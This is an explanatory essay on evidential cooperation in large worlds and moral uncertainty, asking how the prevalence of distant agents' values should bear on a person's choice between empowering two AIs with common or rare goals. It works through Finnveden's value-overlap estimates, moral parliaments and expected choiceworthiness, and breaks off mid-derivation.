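# Weighing common and rare values across the universe when choosing which AIs to empower

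## The choice between AIs and the ideas it rests on

Some people care about what happens everywhere, including in parts of the universe that nothing from Earth can ever reach. If the universe is large enough, those parts contain other agents, many with different values, and a few philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether those values should carry weight in our decisions. Most of their answers draw on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which means promoting the values of distant agents because doing so is evidence that similar agents promote one's own. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, introduced the idea as multiverse-wide superrationality. The subject is still niche, and ECL is not currently a research priority even at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, according to the center's *Overview*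 of the work.

One decision it might affect is which AI systems to empower. Suppose someone can influence which of two AIs gains resources, and neither shares her values. Many agents across the universe hold the values of one AI, C (for common), and very few hold those of the other, R (for rare). For example, C's goal might be a universe full of mathematical knowledge and R's a universe full of green triangles. The example assumes that mathematics is more popular. She likes the two prospects equally little. Should the popularity of C's values elsewhere tip her decision? Popularity here means prevalence, the share of agents who hold a value system (a set of goals that ranks outcomes), weighted by the resources they control. A civilisation with a thousand galaxies counts for more than one with a single planet.

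C and R may both be misaligned AIs. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* defines these as AIs whose values differ greatly from what the evolved species that first created them intended. An AI that faithfully serves the aims of the alien species that created it counts as aligned, even if those aims seem odd to humans.

"Empowering" an AI can mean giving control of resources to a system whose values are already settled, or using training to shape the values of a system that will end up with resources anyway. In the first case, someone who can keep resources away from both C and R may have a better option, such as leaving them with people who share her values. In the second, she takes the AI's future power as given and asks which values it should have. Shaping values is also imprecise for now. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* gives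 broad traits as examples, such as avoiding spite or an unwillingness to compromise, and he finds it very difficult to work out which changes to a misaligned AI would be good or bad.

### Universe-wide and universalist values

Whether distant agents matter to the person choosing depends first on her own values. Finnveden calls someone's values universe-wide if a large enough impact outside our light cone (roughly, the region that a signal from here could reach) would dominate the worth of her actions. She can hold such values even if she thinks she has no influence there, provided that she would care about that influence if she had it. But a faint concern for distant places is not enough if no amount of impact there could outweigh what happens nearby.

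A selfish agent fails the test. Say she wants only her own comfort. Give her influence over a trillion distant planets, and the comfort of their inhabitants still adds nothing to the worth of anything she does. (It is less clear what to say if she counts exact duplicates of herself on other planets as herself. One of the people behind *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, admits in a comment to not having thought through the case of "indexical" values, meaning values that refer to who or where one is.)

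A patriot also fails if she loves her own country as such, since no one can make that country flourish in another galaxy. But patriots often give impartial reasons for their preference, and those who do may pass. Oesterheld's example is someone who favours Sweden over Iran because Sweden is more tolerant of homosexuals. If that is really her reason, she values Sweden only as an instance of tolerance, which can exist on any inhabited planet.

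A total utilitarian wants the sum of welfare to be as large as possible, wherever it occurs, so she passes the test easily. If an act raises welfare by one unit here and by one unit in each of a million distant places, she attributes all but about a millionth of its value to the distant places.

Most people are probably none of these. Oesterheld points out that people in rich countries would save a child from drowning in a nearby pond but give rather little to charity, and he infers that they are somewhat altruistic and care more about near events than distant ones. Finnveden suspects that most humans have a mixture of values, some universe-wide and some not. Arguments about distant agents then apply to the universe-wide part and concern what it should bargain for against the rest.

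A universe-wide concern extends to the whole universe, whereas universalist values, in Oesterheld's term, are those shared by a large fraction of the agents who might cooperate across the universe. R's goal of green triangles is universe-wide, because triangles in distant galaxies count as much as triangles here, but it is certainly not universalist. Although very many agents are presumably selfish, Oesterheld lists egoism among the concerns that agents do not share, because each egoist wants good things for a different person. He takes the same view of loyalty and respect for authority, since agents on many planets may have these attitudes but direct them at different groups and authorities.

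A thought experiment in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* shows why the difference might matter. A million people each own a distant galaxy, and each can fill it either with simulations of herself or with something that everyone values. The simulations serve each owner's personal interest better, but all the owners would be better off if they all switched to the good that everyone values.

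With C and R, I stipulate nothing about selfishness: both value systems are universe-wide, and only C's is universalist.

### Distant agents and correlated choices

This matters in practice only if distant agents exist. Astronomers have found no life beyond Earth, but the universe probably extends far past what telescopes can see, and Oesterheld reviews several theories under which it contains enormous numbers of agents. The least exotic is that space is infinite, which the cosmologist Max Tegmark called the simplest and most popular cosmological model in 2003. Others are eternal inflation, which yields many universes with different physical constants, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which between 10% and 50% of physicists accepted in tentative polls. Only one of these theories has to be true. Oesterheld also argues that even a person with 50% confidence in a large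 universe should plan mainly for that possibility, because her decisions matter much more if many agents decide as she does. An average utilitarian, who cares about mean welfare, could draw the opposite conclusion, because a single act changes the mean more in a small universe.

Nothing anyone does on Earth can causally affect most of such a universe. If distant agents are relevant to the choice between C and R, the connection must be non-causal, and decision theorists disagree about whether non-causal connections count. Under causal decision theory, an agent weighs the possible outcomes of an act by probabilities that depend on the act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* specifies that this dependence is causal and not merely evidential. Under evidential decision theory, an act's being evidence for a good outcome is enough to count in its favor, even if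 the act doesn't cause that outcome.

The standard illustration comes from Hofstadter's June 1983 column *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers* (Hofstadter 1985). In Oesterheld's simplified version, the donation game, 20 people receive the same letter and must each reply "cooperate" or "defect" without communicating with one another. Cooperating adds $2 to every other player's payoff, while defecting adds $5 to the player's own. Each player cares only about her own bank balance, and the players learn from the letter that they think alike about such odd problems.

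| The other 19 players | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | $38 | $43 |
| All defect | $0 | $5 |

A player earns $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do, so a causal decision theorist defects. If all 20 players reason this way, each gets $5 instead of the $38 they would each get if everyone cooperated. But if the players are exact copies of one another, deciding deterministically in identical rooms, they must all make the same choice. Nobody can then get the $43 that a lone defector would earn. Everyone gets either $38 or $5, so an evidential decision theorist cooperates.

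Real players are not copies of one another, so the case for cooperating depends on their acausal influence, the extent to which one's choice is evidence for the choice of an agent one cannot affect causally. In this game, acausal influence (*c*) is how much more likely each other player is to cooperate given that one cooperates oneself. Cooperating costs $5 and brings an expected 19 × $2 × *c*, or $38*c*, so it pays if *c* is above 5/38, about 13%. With a million other players, the threshold drops to one in 400,000, which is why the size of the universe matters so much. However, the game leaves out that in a large universe one's choice is also evidence about agents who *share* one's values, and one might prefer that they pursue those values directly.

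Learning how the other players will act can remove the evidence that a player's own choice gives about theirs. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker, an almost perfect predictor of these games, who tells a player before she posts her reply that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice now tells her almost nothing new about theirs. She can get $7 by defecting or $2 by cooperating, so the argument for cooperation no longer applies, unless she committed herself before hearing the news. On Earth we usually know a good deal about how other people behave, which is one reason Oesterheld thinks the argument has little force here, but we have no such information about distant civilisations.

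Hofstadter ran a version of the game, with different payoffs, on 20 friends and colleagues. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, and the cooperators whose reasons Oesterheld quotes had not been persuaded by the argument. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. Prisoner's dilemma experiments by Shafir and Tversky provide some evidence the other way. People defected 97% of the time when they knew that the other player had defected and 84% when they knew that she had cooperated, but only 63% when they did not know. People would behave roughly this way if they treated their own choice as evidence of the other player's choice, but stopped doing so once they knew what she had chosen. The usual explanation is plain irrationality, however, and Oesterheld leans towards the view that most people lack strong intuitions of this kind.

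Philosophers have not settled on evidential decision theory either. Sylvester Kollin sets out the main arguments in his section of *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of replies to objections. One of the better arguments against causal decision theory is a case by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. An agent must choose between two bets on a proposition P. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false; Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 looks better whether or not P is true. But P is the proposition that the past state of the world was one that would cause her to take Bet 2, so she can expect to lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and win $1 if she takes Bet 2. Ahmed argues that causal decision theorists must still take Bet 1.

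In the best-known case against the evidential theory, a condition causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. Smoking is then evidence of cancer but doesn't cause it, and it seems silly to abstain because of that evidence. Evidentialists reply that the smoker already notices her desire to smoke, so she learns nothing more from the act itself. MacAskill and colleagues also offer a wager for someone who remains undecided. If acausal influence is real, far more is at stake, so even modest confidence in it should guide action. I would not rely on this wager with a reader who finds evidential reasoning absurd, and the defenders of ECL share that discomfort.

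The basic argument for ECL applies the logic of the donation game to values. A large universe contains many agents who reason about such decisions much as we do but want different things. Sometimes one of them can do a lot for the values of others while giving up little of what she values herself. In Oesterheld's example, an agent who wants to reduce suffering has little left to reduce, and she can gain either 1 unit for her own values or 100 units for other agents' values. If she chooses the 100, that is evidence that agents elsewhere who think as she does will also help values other than their own, and some of those agents can reduce a great deal of suffering while giving up little. The agents she helps need not be the ones who help her, and they never communicate. If her choice is strong enough evidence, she therefore serves her own values best by helping other agents with theirs.

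Oesterheld holds that the argument works on most non-causal decision theories, not only evidential decision theory. The most doubted step is how much evidence an agent's choice gives about the choices of others. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) suggests that agents' choices plausibly correlate much more with the choices of those who share their values than with the choices of those who don't.

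### Why another's values might matter

Cooperation is only one reason someone might promote values she does not hold, and how the prevalence of C's values affects her choice depends on the reason.

Her own values may partly agree with C's. Finnveden writes *v* for this value overlap, meaning how much she cares about a benefit to another's values as a fraction of how much she cares about an equal benefit to her own. At *v* = 0.5, she is indifferent between one unit for C's values and half a unit for hers. Once she knows C's goal, how much she likes it does not depend on how many distant agents share it. Prevalence would matter only if she were helping strangers without knowing their values, because she would then have to use the average overlap across everyone she might be helping, and common values count most in that average.

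She may also doubt that her values are right, or that she would keep them after more reflection. If many civilisations arrived at C's values separately, their agreement might be evidence that the values are correct. But the relevant count would then be how many civilisations reached the values independently, not how many resources their holders control. A value system that spread by conquest from one planet to a million galaxies would be very prevalent but would count only once.

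Resources matter for cooperation, since an agent with none cannot help anyone. The relevant quantity is how much power belongs to agents who hold C's values, care about what happens in our part of the universe, and make decisions that correlate with ours. Finnveden's calculation excludes agents with purely local concerns because they have no reason to take part in ECL, so our acausal influence on them is presumably zero. C's values could therefore be far more common than R's in the universe at large but no more common among the agents who might cooperate with us.

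## Uncertainty about one's own values

So far the person choosing between C and R has known what she wants, but most people are less sure. She may be confident that distant galaxies matter and still not know whether it would be good for them to contain pleasure, knowledge, or something that only makes sense to creatures with a history like ours. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. It includes doubt about which moral view is right and about which values she would hold after more reflection.

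*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) deals mainly with uncertainty about which moral view is right, and it assumes that there are moral facts. Someone who rejects moral facts can still use most of its methods by treating her credence in a view (her degree of belief, between 0 and 1) as the probability that she would end up holding it.

### Averaging over moral views

The simplest policy is to act on whichever view seems most likely. MacAskill and colleagues call this My Favorite Theory and object that its advice depends on how one counts theories. Suppose Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which permits killing one person to save ten, and 40% credence in a theory that forbids it. Under this policy, she may kill the one. She then discovers that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions, and she gives each 30%. The policy now forbids the killing, although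 she has learned nothing new about whether it is wrong.

The policy also ignores how much is at stake. In another of their cases, Susan is evenly split over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems sensible, even though she is certain it is wrong.

To get this result, they recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a given view is the strength of the reasons that view provides for choosing it. Write CW₁(A) for the choiceworthiness of option A on the first view and p₁ for her credence in that view, and so on for the others. The expected choiceworthiness of A is then

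p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + …

and she should choose the option with the highest total.

Their main argument is that we already treat ordinary uncertainty this way. Suppose Sophie would never eat a person but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which attributes make something a person. If factual and moral doubts called for different decision rules, she might have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre.

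The formula needs a common scale, however, and moral views don't come with one. For example, utilitarianism favours killing one person to save fifty, while a theory based on rights forbids it. To weigh the two, we have to compare how much is at stake on each. If a theory ranks gambles consistently, its rankings fix the ratios between its own differences in choiceworthiness. But multiplying all its numbers by ten leaves every ranking the same, so the rankings alone don't determine how many units on one theory equal a unit on the other.

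Some philosophers conclude that such comparisons are impossible. Others rescale each theory's scores until the theories match on some statistic, such as range or variance. MacAskill and colleagues keep variance as a fallback for theories that are incomparable, but they deny that we can use such statistics to compare theories in general.

One of their counterexamples concerns how much distant strangers should count. Suppose Sophie at first values the welfare of her family and friends ten times as much as that of strangers, then decides that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might conclude that personal relationships add no value, so that everyone counts as much as a stranger did before. Or she might conclude that she stands in a morally important relationship to everybody, so that everyone counts as much as her family did. The two views rank every act identically. But when she weighs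 them against other views she takes seriously, 20% credence in the second has ten times as much influence on what she should do as 20% credence in the first. A method that uses only each view's pattern of scores can't distinguish the two views.

Sometimes a third view provides the scale for comparing two others. Abel is unsure whether pleasure, artistic and scientific accomplishment, or both matter, but he knows exactly how he would trade one for the other if both did. He can reasonably use the same exchange rate to compare the view on which only pleasure matters with the view on which only accomplishment does. He would need that rate to choose between C, with its universe of mathematics, and an AI devoted to pleasure. Beth has the same doubts but is certain that pleasure and accomplishment would be incomparable if both mattered. She has no such rate, and it would be odd to insist that she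 must have one.

Even when views share a common scale, one can dominate the others. Total utilitarianism counts future people, while a narrower version counts only people alive today. If the two agree about how much a living person's welfare matters, the total version has far more at stake in any decision about the long-term future, because it counts an expected tens of trillions of future people, compared with the seven billion alive when the estimate was made. A small credence in the total version is enough to settle almost every such decision. Universe-wide values would presumably dominate more local ones in the same way.

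MacAskill and colleagues accept that an unlikely moral theory can dominate a decision if it implies that far more is at stake. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, and nobody would conclude from this that destroying the planet mattered less. MacAskill and colleagues are more worried by extreme cases, such as a 1% credence that lying is infinitely wrong outweighing a 99% credence that one should lie to save ten lives. But they reply that ordinary decision theory has the same problem with tiny probabilities of infinite outcomes and hasn't solved it either.

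### A parliament of moral views

Someone who isn't satisfied with that reply can limit the influence of each view directly. Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and one does what they decide. He presented the idea as a metaphor and admitted that it left much unspecified.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give it more definite rules. The delegates can negotiate, make deals and propose new options before they vote. They believe that a lottery will then decide the matter, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes simply wins. (Real politicians would notice the trick sooner or later, but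 imaginary ones need not.)

The parliament and expected choiceworthiness often recommend the same option. In one example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the curry least, but there is no strong objection to it on any of the views she takes seriously, and both methods plausibly recommend it.

Suppose someone has 60% credence that only pleasure matters and 40% credence that only knowledge does, and must choose which of three AIs will control a large region of space. The first would maximise pleasure and the second mathematical knowledge. The third would create minds that enjoy doing mathematics, but would produce less pleasure than the first and less knowledge than the second. We score the best outcome on each view as 100 and the worst as 0, and assume for now that 100 on one view matters as much as 100 on the other.

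| AI | Value if only pleasure matters (60%) | Value if only knowledge matters (40%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Minds that enjoy mathematics | 65 | 45 | 57 |

Expected choiceworthiness favours the pleasure AI. In the parliament, 60 delegates want pleasure and 40 want knowledge. If they fail to agree, they expect a lottery worth 60 to the first group and 40 to the second. The third AI is worth 65 to the first group and 45 to the second, so both gain by agreeing to vote for it. It wins as long as they can trust each other to keep the deal.

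This result depends on the imaginary lottery. If the delegates knew that the most popular option would win, the 60 who want pleasure could ignore everyone else and get 100, which is also what expected choiceworthiness recommends.

Doubling the stakes on the view that only knowledge matters changes the expected values to 60, 80 and 75, so the mathematics AI now has the highest expected choiceworthiness. The compromise AI has the highest only if a point on the knowledge scale is worth between about 1.2 and 1.8 points on the pleasure scale. Newberry and Ord make the same complaint in geometrical terms, arguing that averaging tends to select extreme options and selects compromises only within a narrow range of exchange rates. The parliament still chooses the compromise AI, because each delegate compares options only on her own scale.

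But this indifference to scale can also be a fault. If the chooser believes that twice as much is at stake for knowledge, it is strange that her belief makes no difference to a vote on a single decision. Delegates can express such differences only by trading across several decisions, giving way where little is at stake for them and insisting where a lot is. When the parliament handles decisions one at a time, it can choose a sequence of acts that is worse on every view than another available sequence. Newberry and Ord admit this, and also that the parliament's preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Both problems would disappear if the delegates settled every decision of a lifetime in one session, but nobody could work out what they would decide.

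In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023) drop the voting and study only the bargaining. They apply a version of the Nash solution, a standard rule in economics that picks the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains. This does much of what people hoped the parliament would do, but so does expected choiceworthiness with a suitable statistical scale. In the published abstract, they leave open which method is better. I think someone choosing between AIs should try both and see whether either finds a compromise that the other misses.

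### How much a stranger's benefit is worth

Finnveden offers a way to estimate how much benefits to distant civilisations should count when their values are unknown. He gives each civilisation i a value overlap with our chooser, v(i). If v(i) is half of v(j), the chooser is indifferent between benefiting i for certain and a 50% chance of benefiting j.

Now suppose she can benefit her own values by *x* units or those of a randomly chosen civilisation by one unit. With N civilisations, the second option is worth her average overlap with them,

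f = (v(1) + v(2) + … + v(N)) / N

so she should favour her own values only if *x* is greater than *f*. This leaves out any reason to cooperate. It also avoids the question of how to compare her welfare with theirs, because she is counting their benefits only to the extent that she cares about them herself.

To estimate *f*, Finnveden starts from doubt about his own values. He gives one-third credence to ending up with fairly simple universe-wide values, such as a form of hedonistic utilitarianism, and guesses that one-third of evolved civilisations with universe-wide values would share them. He gives the other two-thirds to complex values that depend on accidents of human evolution. In that case he guesses that he would care about benefits to distant evolved civilisations 10% as much as about benefits to his own values. The average is

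f = ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅔ × 10% ≈ 18%

The estimate leaves out civilisations with purely local values and those run by misaligned AIs. Our chooser therefore can't use it to decide how much to care about C or R if they are misaligned, and even for evolved aliens he calls the numbers terrible.

Changing one or two of the guesses shows how much depends on them.

| Credence in simple values | Share of civilisations holding them | Overlap if one's values are complex | f |
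|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | ⅓ | 10% | 18% |
| ⅔ | ⅓ | 10% | 26% |
| ⅓ | ⅔ | 10% | 29% |
| ⅓ | 1/10 | 10% | 10% |
| ⅓ | ⅓ | 0% | 11% |
| ⅓ | ⅓ | 30% | 31% |

Near the original figures, an error of ten percentage points in the overlap for complex values moves *f* by almost seven points. The same error in the share of civilisations moves it by about three, and in the credence by about two. The overlap matters most and is also very hard to check, because it is a guess about how much we would like what aliens want if our own tastes turned out to be largely historical accidents.

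The calculation also counts the one-third of civilisations that share simple values fully and the rest at zero. If the rest counted for 10%, *f* would rise only to 20%, so this simplification makes little difference.

In the final step, Finnveden is willing to take the expectation over the two possibilities, but he warns that doing so is "by no means obvious" under moral uncertainty. The difficulty is again the need for a common scale. The 18% figure assumes that a unit of benefit to her own values matters equally whether those values turn out to be simple or complex. If it matters ten times as much when they are complex, she should count a random civilisation's benefit at about 11% of her own. If it matters ten times as much when they are simple, the figure is about 29%. Whatever the exchange rate, the figure stays between 10% and a third, which are the answers for complex and simple values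 respectively. I find this fairly reassuring, since the guesses about overlap could easily be wrong by more than that.

A parliament would sometimes decide differently from the average. Two-thirds of its delegates would represent complex values and would count a stranger's benefit at only 10%. If the chooser could have either 0.15 units for her own values or one unit for a random civilisation, averaging would favour helping the stranger, because 0.15 is less than 0.18. The majority in the parliament would prefer the 0.15, and would vote for it if the delegates had nothing else to trade. The two methods disagree in this way for any *x* between 10% and 18%.

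### Why a credence is not a headcount

In the first part of his estimate, Finnveden multiplies one third by one third. The first third is his credence that he would end up with simple values, and the second is the share of civilisations that hold them. Becoming convinced of hedonism would raise his credence to 1 without changing the share. Learning that every civilisation was hedonist would raise the share to 1, but it could raise his credence only if he took their agreement as evidence about what he should value.

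Uncertainty about one's own values is easy to confuse with weighing values by how common they are, because the arithmetic is so similar. MacAskill and colleagues model moral uncertainty on social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They replace the people with moral theories and weight each theory by the decision-maker's credence in it, so a view with 30% of her credence enters the sum exactly as a party with 30% of the voters would. But her credence counts because the view may be right, or may be what she would come to want. A view held by 30% of distant agents might deserve weight because those agents could help her in return, whether or not she finds their view plausible.

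Suppose 60% of agents share C's view that mathematical knowledge is good in itself, but she has only 1% credence in it. On every other view she takes seriously, a universe full of mathematical knowledge is worthless. Measured on a common scale, her overlap with C is then 1%. It would still be 1% if 99% of agents held C's view, unless the extra agreement changed her mind.

In the reverse case, she has 30% credence in R's values, which only one agent in a million holds. It is hard to imagine anyone having that much credence in green triangles, but R's goal could instead be an art form that only makes sense to creatures with an unusual evolutionary history, possibly hers. If the art form has no value on her other views, her overlap with R is 30%. She should then value a benefit to R's goal thirty times as highly as an equal benefit to C's. Weighing the two goals only by how many agents hold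 them would have favoured C by 600,000 to one.

What she learns also affects the two kinds of weight differently. Suppose she thinks for another ten years and becomes certain that mathematics has no value in itself. C's values lose any weight they had because of her doubt, but just as many distant agents still hold them, and any reason to cooperate with those agents remains. Now suppose astronomers somehow establish that we are alone in the universe. The reason to cooperate disappears, but a 30% credence in R's goal gives her as much reason to promote it as before.

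Prevalence does matter when she is helping civilisations at random, as in Finnveden's estimate. The more common a value she cares little about is, the less she should care about helping a random civilisation. For example, if 60% of civilisations hold values that she counts at 1%, then *f* can't be higher than about 41%, even if she fully shares the values of all the others.

### People with mixed values

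For people whose values are only partly universe-wide, Finnveden presents his advice as what the universe-wide part "should advocate and bargain for". This covers both people who are unsure whether universe-wide values are right and pluralists, who may have no doubts but care about several things.

How much weight a person's universe-wide values get depends heavily on how the person handles the conflict with their other values. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness, on a common scale that counts a distant person's welfare as highly as a neighbour's, would give universe-wide values almost all the weight, for the same reason that total utilitarianism overwhelmed its rival earlier. Under a moral parliament, a person with 20% credence in universe-wide values would give them 20% of the delegates, however many galaxies are at stake.

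A simpler version of the same idea is to divide resources. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores an internal bargain in which each view's representative receives a share of a person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that view. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant say that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, but they found no existing theory of moral uncertainty that supported the practice. Someone with £10,000 to give and 20% credence in universe-wide values would set aside £2,000 for those values. An argument about distant civilisations could then change how she spends the £2,000 without increasing the amount.

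Finnveden similarly feels that learning how large the far future could be has already made him about as unselfish as abstract facts about the stakes can make him. So there isn't much room for him to become less selfish on hearing that his choices might also be evidence about distant agents.

A choice between two AIs is harder to divide than £10,000, but a person can still compromise between her values by giving some more influence over one decision and less over another. If C and R would be equally bad for her family and her country, her local concerns give her no reason to prefer either. She could then let her universe-wide values decide, and in return give her local concerns slightly more influence elsewhere, perhaps over how much she gives to charity. The concessions to her local concerns would have to be much larger if one of the AIs were more dangerous to the people around her.

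Finnveden asks whether a person who reaches her decisions through a messy compromise of this kind would have more trouble influencing agents whose values are entirely universe-wide, but says he hasn't worked out the details. Her choice might depend on how much her family happened to need that year, which would make it weaker evidence about what those agents will do. This problem would matter less if most of the agents who care about distant places also have mixed values.

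## Helping other values to gain help for one's own

If our chooser sees no value at all in mathematical knowledge, value overlap and moral uncertainty give her no reason to promote C's values, but ECL might still give her one.

The argument for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) has four premises about an agent deciding whether to help other values. First, some distant agents have values different from hers. Second, some of those agents face a choice like hers. Third, her choice is evidence about theirs. Fourth, they can promote her values where they live.

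### Different values, similar choices

The first premise could be false, because agents who reason as she does might also want what she wants. Some moral realists think that any rational agent who investigates morality will arrive at the same values. If they are right, there may be little to trade. Oesterheld replies that decision theories are about how to pursue goals, not which goals to have. He imagines 20 sadists who play the donation game for hours of torturing a slave instead of dollars. If their decisions correlate strongly enough, each of them does best by cooperating, and the total amount of torture goes up. He also points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who both write about AI and ethics, agree that non-causal considerations matter but have very different values. Two people from one planet are weak evidence about the rest of the universe, but they show that agents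 can agree on this and still have different values.

The second premise doesn't require other agents to have the same options. The agent who wants to reduce suffering has little left to reduce, while her counterpart elsewhere might care mainly about art and live in a world full of interesting things but also of wars and suffering animals. She could build a happy, artistic society, and her counterpart could relieve suffering. These projects are very different, but both agents are choosing between a small gain for their own values and a large gain for someone else's.

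The third premise needs only weak evidence about any single agent. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us, perhaps because they have never heard of this kind of reasoning. If our cooperating makes each of the remaining agents just one percentage point more likely to cooperate, and there are a billion of them, we can expect ten million more cooperators. We may also benefit many free riders, but that doesn't reduce what the ten million do for us.

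If the agents decide mostly independently of one another, the payoff is nearly certain, so this differs from Pascal's mugging, a similar-looking puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff determines a decision. Oesterheld compares it to a box of a million balls, where each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, so we can be confident that the box contains quite a few blue balls. The comparison fails if all the correlations depend on a single unknown, such as whether evidential reasoning is right. The strength of ECL depends heavily on how strongly our choices correlate with those of agents who have *different* values, which is a harder question.

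### What agents can do for one another

The fourth premise has to hold in both directions, because an agent who gains nothing from the arrangement has no reason to take part. Someone who cares only about following her own rules gains nothing from acts in other galaxies. (Many people who follow rules also want others to follow them, however. Someone who avoids lying usually dislikes lies in general, and distant agents could presumably reduce the number of lies.)

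Oesterheld describes several agents who would be hard or impossible to help. The Namuhs are a distant species keenly interested in decision theory, but they care only about Namuhs, who can't exist under our laws of physics. In another case, a queen who wants paperclips and a king who wants staples rule separate universes, each with a hundred tons of steel. Any steel one ruler uses for the other's goal is unavailable for their own, so they have nothing to gain from cooperating. Oesterheld expects such cases to be rare because most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible. For example, the same society can be both happy and virtuous.

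In one of his cases, a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians wants to discover interesting theorems, but proving a theorem that one of them already knows adds nothing of value to them. We don't know what they have proved, and they would probably find anything we could find. If the distant agents who share C's values are like these mathematicians, empowering C would do very little for them, however numerous they are. It would do much more if they wanted mathematics to flourish in as many places as possible.

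It is also hard to help agents without knowing what they want. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a future that lacked one small part of them could lose almost all its worth. Without our dislike of boredom, for example, the future might consist of a single perfect experience repeated forever. If alien values are equally fragile, most attempts to serve them will fail. Oesterheld thinks this is overstated, because a boring universe full of happiness is still much better than one full of suffering. A cooperator also doesn't have to benefit any particular species. If the values of evolved agents lie close together, an attempt to serve one species that goes slightly wrong will serve another, but if they form small clusters with large gaps between them, it may serve nobody. Oesterheld illustrates both possibilities but has no evidence for either.

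### Help without reciprocity

Unlike most cooperation on Earth, ECL doesn't rely on participants being able to reward or punish one another, and the agents our chooser helps may be unable to do anything for her. Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, illustrate this with three agents who know they make decisions in very similar ways.

| Agent | Can keep | Or can give |
|---|---|---|
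| A | $1 | $4 to B |
| B | $1 | $5 to C |
| C | $2 | $7 to A |

In this table, C is an agent with some money, not the AI. A can help only B, and only C can help A. If everyone keeps the money, they get $1, $1 and $2. If everyone gives, they get $7, $4 and $5. A can reason that each of them faces the same choice between keeping and giving, so if she gives, C probably gives too, even though C will never receive anything from her. In that case, she gives up $1 and gets $7.

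Ordinary reciprocity can sometimes also support a circle like this. In Oesterheld's version, six players sit in a circle, and each can take $2 or give $5 to the next player. If they play many rounds, each player can treat the next one as the previous player treated her, so that generosity eventually returns to the giver. But a single player who doesn't pass it on can stop it from returning. Correlation doesn't depend on generosity being passed along, because each player's choice is direct evidence about the choice of the player before her, however large the circle is.

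If the players form a long line instead of a circle, the first player can't receive help and the last can't give any. Repeating the game wouldn't encourage giving, because a player's actions never affect the people before her. But if the players don't know their positions, each almost certainly has a predecessor who is reasoning in the same way. A player whose choice correlates strongly with her predecessor's can expect about $5 if she gives and $2 if she doesn't.

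Cooperation can break down if the players know their positions. The first player has no predecessor to influence, so she keeps her $2. The second can predict this and keeps hers, and so on. Oesterheld thinks they could avoid this by committing to give before they learn their positions.

He applies the same reasoning to a powerful civilisation that encounters a primitive one. It could seize the weaker civilisation's resources without risk of retaliation. But it doesn't know whether it is the strongest civilisation anywhere, and sparing the weaker one would be evidence that stronger civilisations will spare it.

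Our chooser can still ignore agents who don't cooperate in this way at all. She has nothing to fear from others doing the same, because she does cooperate. But if she helps only agents who are able to help her, those agents may apply the same test to her, and she will fail it whenever she can do nothing for them. A draft of the explainer *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* similarly argues that if we cooperate only with agents who know how to benefit us, they are more likely to demand the same of us, and we know very little about what aliens want. She should therefore ask whether the distant holders of C's values cooperate with others, not whether they could ever repay her.

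### How much more a stranger counts

Finnveden's model estimates how much difference this makes. The chooser again decides between *x* units for her own values and one unit for a random civilisation's values. Without ECL, the threshold for *x* was *f*, her average value overlap with the N civilisations.

With ECL, she also has acausal influence c(i) over each civilisation i. In the model, this is the probability that civilisation i takes the action analogous to hers because of the correlation between them. Otherwise it acts independently of her.

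Suppose she favours her own values. Each civilisation i is then more likely, by c(i), to benefit *its* own values by *x* units. She counts this benefit at x × v(i), where v(i) is her overlap with that civilisation. Adding up over all the civilisations, the first option is worth

x × Σ c(i)v(i)

Suppose instead that she helps a random civilisation. Each civilisation is then more likely, by c(i), to do the same. Such an act is worth *f* to her whoever performs it, since the beneficiary is random, so the second option is worth

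f × Σ c(i)

She should favour her own values only if the first total is larger, which means

x > f × Σ c(i) / Σ c(i)v(i)

The sums have no separate term for her own act. We could add it as one more civilisation with c = 1 and v = 1, but this makes no noticeable difference when there are enough other civilisations.

The fraction on the right is how many times more weight she should give to a random civilisation's values because of ECL. Since v(i) is never above 1, the fraction is never below 1. To estimate it, Finnveden defines two averages:

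a = Σ c(i)v(i) / Σ v(i)

b = Σ c(i)(1 − v(i)) / Σ (1 − v(i))

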